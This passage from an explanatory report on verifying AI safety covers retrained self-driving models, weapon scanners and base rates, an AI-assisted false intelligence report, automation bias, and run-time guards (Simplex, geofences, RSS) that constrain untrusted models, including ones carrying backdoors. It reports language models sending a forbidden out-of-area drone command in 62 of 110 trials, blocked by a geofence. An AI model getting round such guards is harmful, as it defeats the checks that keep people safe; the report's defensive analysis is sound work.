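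Retraining a neural network can change any of its weights, and engineers cannot confine the effect to one kind of situation. Suppose an old model fails in 100 out of a million encounters and its replacement fails in 60. The new model is better on average, but if only 20 of the failures are the same, the update has introduced 40 new ones in situations that the old model handled correctly. Road users and operators may have come to rely on the old behaviour in those situations.

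Miles driven by earlier versions do not count in full as evidence that a new version is safe. One faulty release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix began. At Waymo's present pace of about 4 million miles a week, a version would cover about 28 million miles in seven weeks. If nobody died in that time, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would still be about 10.7 per 100 million miles, roughly ten times the human rate.

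The earlier miles are still useful because much of the car stays the same and the same company develops each version. But to rely on them, engineers need a reason to believe the change did no harm. The school-bus fault shows how hard that is to establish, since a change to prediction caused a failure in a different part of the system.

### Regression tests and staged release

Regression testing runs a new version of the model through a stored set of situations and compares its behaviour with the old version's. The set may include simulated scenes, recordings from real drives and every failure engineers have already fixed. This is a good way to check whether an old fault has returned or a familiar manoeuvre has got worse.

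The tests can only find faults in situations that somebody has stored, and they have to measure the right thing. In the school-bus incidents, a car could stop correctly and then set off too early. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would pass both the old version and the faulty one. The other vehicles in a recording also cannot react if the new version behaves differently. If the new version brakes sooner than the old one did, the recorded car behind might drive straight through the test car. Simulated traffic can react, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

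In a staged release, the operator installs a new version on a few cars, watches for problems and gradually adds more cars. Those cars can encounter situations that nobody thought to store for testing. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and 1% of it gets the new version, those cars cover about 40,000 miles in the first week. A fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles would appear about four times. A fault that occurs once every million miles would have about a 4% chance of appearing that week, but would appear about four times a week once the whole fleet had the update.

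Staged release limits the harm from common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. The first known school-bus incident happened only after most of Waymo's cars had the new software. An operator also needs staff who look for incidents that do not end in a crash, and a quick way to return to the previous version.

California regulators also use stages, requiring 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash put the 95% upper bound on the crash rate at 60 per million miles. That is about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 2026 comparison with Waymo, as reported by TechSpot. A test of this length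 can expose a very poor system but cannot show that an update has made a good one slightly worse.

### When people adapt

The Uber car had a human operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it.

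The NTSB criticised Uber's oversight as well as the operator. The company could check whether its operators were paying attention but rarely did, and it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. An operator who has watched a car handle the same route dozens of times has little reason to expect the next trip to be different. Such a car's safety depends partly on how attentive its operators remain after months of uneventful driving, which a short trial cannot measure.

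Remote assistants can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. A better model would not have prevented the error if the car still acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

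Pedestrians may also step out in front of driverless cars more often if they learn that the cars nearly always stop. Suppose a car avoids 999 out of every 1,000 people who do this. If people start stepping out ten times as often, the car will hit ten times as many of them, even though its software and success rate haven't changed. To detect such a change, the operator has to keep counting how often people step out, as well as how often the car fails to stop.

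## Why is threat identification especially hard to verify?

A threat-identification model estimates whether a person, object or vehicle is dangerous. Schools and transit systems use such models to look for guns and knives, and armed forces use them to pick out missiles, aircraft and vehicles. These models share the problems of a pedestrian detector, including that no formula defines what they should find. They are harder to verify than a navigation model for four other reasons. Real threats are rare, so most alarms are false even when the model is accurate. Opponents study the system and adapt to it. The people who run it often never learn whether it was right. It may also have no harmless default, because a false alarm and a missed threat can both kill.

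### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one in every 100,000 people who enter a station carries a gun. A scanner detects 95% of the guns and raises a false alarm for 1% of the people without one. Among a million people, ten are armed, and the scanner flags 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 unarmed people, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is true.

In general, let p be the share of people who are armed (the base rate), d the share of armed people the scanner detects, and f the share of unarmed people it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are true is then

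pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When threats are rare, the share of alarms that are true depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If one person in 100,000 carries a gun, even a scanner that caught every gun but flagged 1% of unarmed people would be right in only about one alarm in 1,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that to about one in 100. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the base rate, before half the alarms were true.

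Overall accuracy doesn't reveal any of this. The original scanner classifies 99% of people correctly, but a scanner that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of them correctly.

An operator can also reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the scanner sounds an alarm, but it will then miss more guns. The last column of this table assumes that the scores of armed and unarmed people follow two bell curves of equal width:

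| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million people | True alarms, if the scanner still detects 95% of guns | Guns detected, if the operator only raises the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 81% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11.5 | 60% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 38% |

A better model can cut false alarms tenfold without missing more guns. Raising the alarm threshold to get the same reduction increases the share of guns missed from 5% to 19%.

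Cameras are even more prone to false alarms because they score the same scene repeatedly. A camera that scores ten frames a second produces 864,000 scores a day. If each score had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a false alarm, a school with 100 cameras would get about 86 false alarms a day, though in practice they would come in clusters.

### Scanners and cameras in use

In the summer of 2024, New York City tested walk-through scanners at 20 subway stations for about a month. The scanners, made by the US company Evolv, use a trained model to tell weapons from other metal objects. The police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. So 4.3% of scans produced a false alarm, and about one alarm in 11 was for a knife. The police did not say how many of the knives were illegal to carry.

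The trial provides good evidence about false alarms but almost none about whether the scanners detect guns. At the trial's false alarm rate, three million subway rides a day would produce about 129,000 false alarms daily. If one rider in 100,000 carried a gun, there was less than a 3% chance that even one gun would pass through the scanners during the whole trial.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a stabbing, and a higher sensitivity setting adopted afterwards produced a false-alarm rate of 50%. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The case concerned advertising,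 so it did not establish how many weapons the scanners detect, but the school's experience illustrates the threshold problem.

On 20 October 2025, an Omnilert camera system flagged a 16-year-old with a crisp packet as a possible threat outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. The school district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know that and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said the system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to pass possible threats to people for checking.

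That defence is partly fair, since the reviewers did catch the model's mistake. The dangerous fault was that the cancellation did not stop the police response. A supplier that tests only the model and the reviewers would miss this fault, so it cannot say how often its product sends armed police to a child.

### What nobody finds out

Testers can count false alarms easily because each one leads to a search. If 300,000 unarmed passengers passed through without a false alarm, testers could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000. A busy station could supply that many passengers in days.

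Missed weapons are hard to count because someone who carries a gun past a scanner and never uses it leaves no record. Suppose guards find nine guns among a million people. The scanner may have detected 90% of ten guns or 45% of twenty, and the operator's records would look the same. The records also would not show how many armed people saw the scanner and turned back.

Testers can send volunteers through a scanner with weapons. If it catches all of the first 59, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, but only for those weapons, carried in those ways. Road testers can observe how often people cross the street or how often it snows, but nobody has comparable records of how attackers conceal guns, because successful attempts mostly go unrecorded.

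In war, the evidence of whether a target was correctly identified may be destroyed in the strike or lie in enemy territory. Even when the result of a strike is clear, it may be hard to tell what caused it. After a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026 killed more than 150 people, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error instead. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. To estimate a model's error rate from such a campaign, an engineer would have to know, for each strike, what the model contributed and what people added or overlooked.

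### Opponents who adapt

A failure rate describes faults that arise by chance. Suppose a scanner always detects 19 common types of weapon and always misses a twentieth. A test with equal numbers of each type gives a detection rate of 95%. An attacker who learns about the gap will bring the twentieth type, which the scanner will miss.

Attackers can find such gaps at little risk by carrying harmless objects of various shapes through the scanner and seeing which ones set off an alarm. If each of ten disguises has an independent 5% chance of getting past the scanner, there is a 40% chance that at least one will work, and the attacker can use it again the next day. Stickers and other altered objects can mislead scanners as they do driving models, and attackers have a much stronger motive to use them here.

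Military opponents have more ways to make a model fail. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive on autonomous weapons lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. An enemy can also hide some equipment and tactics until a war starts, so testers have no examples of them. Once fighting begins, both sides adapt to each other, and a detection rate measured in the spring may be wrong by the autumn. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides.

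### When both errors kill

When an autonomous car can't reliably identify an object, it can usually slow down. Stopping can be dangerous, especially on a freeway, but in most places it is the safer mistake. A threat-identification system often has no similarly safe option. If it misses a real gun, people may die, and if it mistakes an umbrella for a gun, armed police may be sent and kill the person carrying it.

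A simple comparison shows when acting on an alarm makes sense. Let P be the probability that the threat is real, L the harm from ignoring a real threat, and H the harm from acting against a harmless person. Acting does less harm on average when

P × L > (1 − P) × H.

If L and H are equal, a response is justified only when the threat is more likely real than not. For the station scanner, where one alarm in 1,050 is true, ignoring a gun would have to be more than 1,000 times as harmful as the response. That could be true if the response is asking someone to open a bag, but hardly if it is pointing a rifle at every person flagged.

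A warship's crew may have no time for a gentler response. A missile flying at 280 metres a second covers 14 kilometres in 50 seconds. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles fired by Houthi rebels in Yemen. The ship fired at both, shot one down and nearly hit the other, according to Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation. If the jets had been missiles, holding fire might have led to the loss of the ship. Business Insider attributes the mistake to the crew and does not mention AI, so the incident also shows that people, the usual alternative to a model, make the same kind of mistake.

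The values of L and H are political and moral judgements that change with the situation. A threshold that suits a ship under attack would be reckless in peacetime near a civilian airport. Engineers can verify that a system applies the threshold they set, but they cannot show that the threshold is right by testing the model.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the report was wrong and that AI had helped to produce it. Their CNN story relied on four people familiar with the episode, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started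 a war".

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the result in the usual format for intelligence reports. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

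The account still rests on CNN's anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Shostack (2026) notes in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* that it is also unclear whether the ship was merchant or naval.

The analyst was using a chatbot, not a classifier built to recognise weapons components. A cargo classifier would have a fixed set of answers with a score for each, and testers could estimate its false-alarm rate by running it on thousands of known manifests. An analyst can ask a chatbot anything in any words, and it replies fluently whether or not it has good grounds. No single false-alarm rate could cover all those uses. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, and with such a low base rate, even a source that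 was usually right about cargo would be wrong in most of its reports of such parts.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and readers would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the sources. The US military and intelligence agencies also share no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Shostack, a security consultant, suggests simple remedies, such as a checklist where analysts record whether they have checked the key facts, or a commander who asks which parts came from AI. Either might have exposed the error before the aircraft took off.

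### How much human review helps

People stopped the operation against the ship and cancelled the alert in Baltimore County, so human review catches some errors. How many it catches depends on how often reviewers see a real threat and how much they trust the machine.

Suppose guards at the station review every alarm, dismissing 99% of the false ones and confirming 90% of the real ones. For each million passengers, they confirm about 100 false alarms and eight or nine real ones. About one in 13 confirmed alarms is real, compared with one in 1,050 before the review, but most of the people the guards confirm as armed are still unarmed. Reviewing the images also takes the guards 28 hours, at ten seconds an alarm.

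The guards are unlikely to stay that good. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A later study by Wolfe and other colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. True alarms in the example are about ten times rarer than tools were in the 1% version of the experiment. If the guards missed 30% of the guns the scanner flagged, the scanner and guards together would catch only about two thirds of all guns.

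Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence, adds to the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right about when to respond and others with only the gauges. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted.

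The students were not professionals, and nobody would die if they were wrong. But the result undermines the common assumption that adding a person to a system adds that person's unaided skill. To find out how well a guard reviews alarms, testers have to measure the guard working with the model, at a realistic alarm rate and after hours of false alarms.

In a more recent experiment that comes closer to military work, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make some operators worse at reviewing AI suggestions.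 Training that shows them examples of the system's own mistakes seems more promising, although the experiment did not test that.

Review also fails when the reviewer sees only what the model saw. If a blurred image makes a phone look like a pistol, a reviewer looking at the same image may make the same mistake. The officials who examined the intelligence about the ship went back to the underlying material, which is a much stronger check than rereading a report. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. Human review also needs people with the skill and time to do it, and Shanahan described targeting as a career field that had withered for two decades.

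### What US rules require of autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has switched it on. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, despite a common belief, does not require a person to approve each attack. As War on the Rocks explains, it also requires some autonomous weapons to pass two extra rounds of senior review, one before entering the acquisition process and another before use.

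According to CSIS, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. That put the deadline for the update in early September. The details here come from the 2023 version, which the update may have changed.

The directive requires hardware and software tests to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or seek the operator's input. It must also be robust enough to keep failures unlikely and limit their consequences. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that operators need training in what the autonomy can and cannot do "in realistic operational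 conditions", and an interface they can readily understand.

These aims are sensible, and the requirement about adaptive opponents addresses the central problem. But the directive sets no numerical failure rate comparable to aviation's one per billion hours, and it leaves testers to decide how many countermeasures are enough. Testers can imitate the tactics they know about, but not those an enemy will invent after seeing the weapon in action.

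The extra review has had little publicly known use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had granted waivers. Congress has since passed a law that requires the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Senators Coons and Reed, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI into law.

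None of this would have covered the chatbot in the ship incident, because people decided on the operation. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which is where it says lethal decisions are increasingly made. This would close an important gap, but the definition would probably still exclude a chatbot that only answers an analyst's questions.

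### Why acceptance testing falls short

Military buyers traditionally test a finished product against its contract requirements and accept it if it passes. Among other objections to this approach, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses argue that no test programme can cover every context. The problem is greater for weapons, because opponents deliberately create new contexts.

An ordinary test records what a system did but not why. If a weapon correctly ignores a bus, it may have recognised the bus or failed to detect anything. The test result is the same in both cases, but only recognition would be reassuring. To distinguish them, testers need instruments that record what the system perceived and how it reached its decision, and developers have to build these in from the start.

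Performance also depends on tactics and operator training. An operator who knows that a model confuses tractors with armoured vehicles can keep it away from farmland. Testing the machine alone therefore leaves out part of what makes it safe or dangerous. Autonomous systems working together may also behave in ways that none does alone. For example, two drones that each avoid other aircraft correctly could keep forcing each other off course.

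Finally, acceptance testing happens once, but developers retrain models on new data after delivery, and they may need to do so quickly to respond to enemy countermeasures. If a full test programme takes six months and a model needs replacing every six weeks, the model will be out of date before testing ends. The military then has to choose between fielding a model it has barely tested and keeping one that the enemy already knows how to fool.

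## How can a system be made safe around a model that is not trusted?

Engineers can build a safe system around an untrusted model if something simpler can stop the model in time. The model proposes actions, a small conventional program checks them, and a backup controller takes over when an action fails the check. This works very well when ordinary instruments can measure the danger, for example by measuring the distance to a boundary, but much less well when the checking program needs its own trained model to detect the danger.

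### The Simplex architecture

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex design: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to teams of AI agents, credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha.

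The safe controller can be less capable than the model. A delivery drone's model may plan a route through wind and traffic, while its backup can only stop and hover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a separation of capability from authority. The model is the more capable controller, but the monitor can take control of the vehicle away from it.

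Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, which covers unmanned aircraft containing software too complex to verify in the usual way. According to Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, the standard was published in October 2017 and grew out of NASA's work with the FAA on automatic ground-collision avoidance. On an F-16 fighter, such a system compares the flight path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers built it to rescue human pilots, but the same arrangement can supervise a neural network, and Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues recommend the standard for that purpose in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. As He and Schumann explain in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, the monitor is conventional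 software that engineers certify separately. The system can therefore rely on the monitor to decide whether to use the model's untrusted output.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system within its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks this by simulating the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time from the aircraft's current state. The state belongs to the safe set if the simulated aircraft stays within every limit throughout and ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The model's commands are unrestricted inside the safe set. The backup takes over at the edge, where by definition it can still keep the aircraft safe.

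### A geofence at 20 metres per second

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a vehicle must not cross. Suppose a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s is flying straight at one. After the guard detects a problem, half a second passes before the drone starts to slow down, and it then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. The guard must therefore act at least 60 metres from the boundary. For a speed v, a delay t and braking a, the distance is

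vt + v²/(2a).

At 10 m/s it is only 17.5 metres, so the guard can let a slower drone come much closer.

The guard needs only a position, a speed and this formula. Unlike a pedestrian detector, it has an exact specification and takes a few lines of code, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the model outputs. The backup would stop the drone whether the model steered at the fence because of a gap in its training data, a sticker on a sign or a planted trigger. Even a cryptographic backdoor that no efficient test can find could not take the drone across the fence. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes 110 trials in which language models were ordered to fly a drone out of its permitted area. The models declined in 48 trials and sent the command in the other 62, and the geofence rejected it every time.

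The guarantee covers only the fence, so the model could still fly the drone into a tree inside it. It also depends on assumptions about the drone, and small errors in them add up:

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 m |
| Position may be wrong by 5 m | 65 m |
| Delay is 1 s | 70 m |
| Model can accelerate at 4 m/s² during the delay, beyond 20 m/s | 71 m |
| Braking is only 3 m/s², for instance because of a tailwind | 77 m |
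| All four changes together | 123 m |

The weakest assumption may be that the drone's measured position is correct. In cities, signals reflected from buildings can shift a satellite position by tens of metres, according to *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026). An attacker can also send false satellite signals. In either case, the guard would calculate correctly from the wrong position, and the drone might cross the fence.

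The model must also have no way to interfere with the guard. If the two share a computer, the model might use so much processing time that the guard reacts late, or a software fault might overwrite the guard's memory. Engineers prevent this by partitioning the system, so that a fault in one part cannot spread to another.

Finally, the backup has to work. If a drone 60 metres up loses all power at 20 m/s, it takes about 3.5 seconds to fall and travels about 70 metres, ignoring air resistance. A guard that allowed only for braking distance would let it land outside the fence. NASA's SAFEGUARD system continuously calculates where the drone would hit the ground after a total loss of power. If the path to that point crosses the boundary, it orders the drone to land at once.

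### Flight trials

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that included SAFEGUARD. NASA made 115 drone flights with an independent monitor watching a commercial autopilot. The monitor only recorded what it would have done in the first 61 flights, but could act in the other 54. It ordered a hover when the drone came within 50 feet of a building, and an immediate landing when the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left. If several hazards appeared at once, it chose the most urgent response. In one flight that Ancel and colleagues analyse in detail, it intervened four times, each time as intended.

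The trial was a better test of the monitor's logic than of how it would perform in real danger, because the buildings and crowds existed only in software. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that this fell short of full validation. The backup was also not independent, because hovering and landing were modes of the same autopilot that the monitor was checking. If the autopilot had lost control of the drone, the monitor would have had no other system to switch to.

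In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a guard on a modified F-16. A human pilot played the part of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. For example, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The backup was a level U-turn. Instead of switching to it abruptly, the guard mixed its commands with the pilot's. The backup's share was

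e^(−βh),

where h measures how far the aircraft is inside its safe set and β sets how quickly the guard's influence grows. At the edge, h is zero and the backup has full control. Far inside, its share is close to zero.

The guard passed all 14 tests over five flights. That record alone gives only 95% confidence that the guard would fail fewer than 19% of such tests. A proof that the aircraft cannot leave the safe set is stronger evidence, and the flights checked the proof's assumptions. One of those assumptions was slightly wrong. According to the mathematical model of the aircraft, the load on the pilot could not exceed the limit, but the actual load briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g.

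Other demonstrations have put guards around neural networks with known faults. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer reports that a guard based on ASTM F3269 kept an aircraft safe while a defective network steered it during taxiing. A network with a known defect is a good test of a guard because a sound network could take years to fail.

### Guards that step in too often

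A useful guard must keep a drone inside its fence without overriding the model when nothing is wrong. If the guard allowed for all the errors in the table above, it would step in 123 metres from the fence. A drone that matched the original figures would need only 60 metres to stop, so the guard would act about three seconds too early.

Designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system had to decide when an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), they measured how many seconds remained before the escape manoeuvre could no longer avoid the ground. Test pilots rated the timing of recoveries and how anxious they felt, and their ratings led to a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

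Ancel and colleagues do not report how often their monitor intervened needlessly, and staged hazards would be a poor basis for estimating it. Zongo and Wei found frequent needless intervention in a simulation of about 65 delivery drones flying along crossing routes, each with a trained model that adjusted its speed. They added errors to the drones' satellite-based positions and tested a guard that overrode any speed change it classified as unsafe. At its most cautious setting, the guard overrode nearly every decision when the position errors were small, but it did not reduce near-collisions.

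The guard predicted only one second ahead and assumed the other drone would keep its speed. The Simplex switching rule requires a check that a complete escape manoeuvre is still possible, and the guard did not make one. The trained model had learned to resolve encounters over many seconds, and the guard interrupted those manoeuvres without substituting better ones.

Zongo and Wei had more success changing the model's input than its output. Their program calculated the most dangerous traffic positions consistent with the possible position errors and gave those to the model. Near-collisions fell from an average of 0.24 per simulation run to 0.02. When the satellite positions were accurate, however, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 because the model was avoiding dangers that were not there. This method also relies on the model to respond sensibly, so it offers no protection against a backdoor.

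A well-matched guard can help a model complete its task as well as keep it safe. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one mission in 7 of 36 attempts without a guard and in 20 of 36 with one. Across a larger set of missions, the guard intervened almost seven times per mission, for example by backing the drone off or nudging it. Such frequent intervention suggests that the guard was helping to control the drone throughout the mission, not just acting as a last resort.

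Frequent handovers can be dangerous in themselves. He and Schumann warn that an abrupt switch can damage an aircraft, and that a badly designed system may switch repeatedly between controllers. Their design makes the change gradually. It also has two networks for the same task and tries the other network before resorting to the backup.

Guards can also issue conflicting commands. A geofence guard might command a turn towards a tower while an obstacle guard commands a turn away from it. NASA's solution, in Skoog's account, is to rank hazards by their consequences, so that avoiding a collision with another aircraft takes priority over protecting property. Even a good ranking deals only with immediate danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards don't check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. For example,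 a drone could stay inside its geofence but run too low on battery to fly home.

### When the guard has to see

A car's guard cannot measure its distance from a pedestrian by satellite. It has to find the pedestrian first, which is the task that nobody can specify or verify. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of arranging models and guards. In their terms, an action guard checks a proposed action against a picture of the surroundings that trained models have built. A backup guard uses only conventional software and sensing:

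| Design | Can engineers assure it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No | Nothing checks it |
| Model with an action guard | No | An error in perception misleads both |
| Model with an action guard that has its own trained perception | No | Neither picture is assured, and nothing compares them |
| Two trained perception systems that build one shared picture, with an action guard | Weakly | They may make the same mistake |
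| Model with a backup guard | Yes | The backup doesn't rely on trained perception |
| Model with an action guard and a backup guard | Yes | The backup provides the assurance, and the action guard makes it intervene less often |
| Two trained perception systems, an action guard and a backup guard | Yes | The backup provides the assurance and should intervene even less often |

Every "yes" in the table comes from the backup guard. That "yes" is easy to justify for a drone inside a geofence. For a car, the backup might be a radar that triggers emergency braking when something is close ahead. Engineers may be able to assure such a system, but only for the hazards it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a classification that sorts 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead addresses only some of them. They also cite American Automobile Association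 tests in which existing emergency-braking systems helped prevent rear-end crashes but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at intersections. For a city car, the table's "yes" is therefore a goal that no simple backup has yet been shown to reach.

The other layers are meant to make the backup's crude responses rare. Suppose a car's model identifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The backup can't distinguish a box from a boulder, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A separate safety layer that also treats the box as an unknown obstacle could have changed lanes earlier. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steers it back from unusual conditions, and a fully assured shutdown system acts if both fail.

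Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple backups, each suited to one situation. Radar with emergency braking might work in slow traffic, while a motorway might need a system that looks further ahead and slows the vehicle gradually. Another assured component would have to recognise the situation and choose the right backup. That sounds easier than recognising every pedestrian, but a mistake by this component could disable the protection.

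Changing the task may be better than building a more capable guard. For example, a shuttle bus that shares the street with pedestrians needs trained perception, but if the operator moves it to a fenced track, a conventional guard may be enough.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of rules for an action guard. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. It expresses careful driving as formulas, including one for the gap a car should leave behind the vehicle ahead. The gap has to be large enough to avoid a collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating:

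vt + ½At² + (v + At)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car takes time t to respond, may accelerate at up to A in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If both travel at 20 m/s, with t = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be about 40 metres.

The formula resembles the geofence calculation, and a guard can check it just as easily, whatever the model proposes. But the guard relies on perception to detect and measure the vehicle ahead, whereas the geofence is fixed. If perception overestimates that vehicle's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated gap shrinks to about 35 metres and the guard allows the car to follow too closely. If perception misses the vehicle, the guard applies no gap.

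Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of RSS and similar proposals, which usually rely on the same perception system as the model they guard. RSS can stop a planner from tailgating a vehicle that the perception system has detected, but it cannot compensate for a pedestrian the system has missed, so safety then depends entirely on the backup.

A guard can reduce this dependence with separate sensors and a simpler task. It only needs to detect that something is there, not whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian, and it can keep a wide safety margin around the object. In Uber's crash, a guard like this would not have lost track of the pedestrian each time her label changed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and lets the trained and safe systems share information. The difficulty is keeping the guard from treating every shadow or plastic bag as an obstacle.

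### When two channels fail together

Two perception systems that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 will both miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and there are good reasons to expect that they are not.

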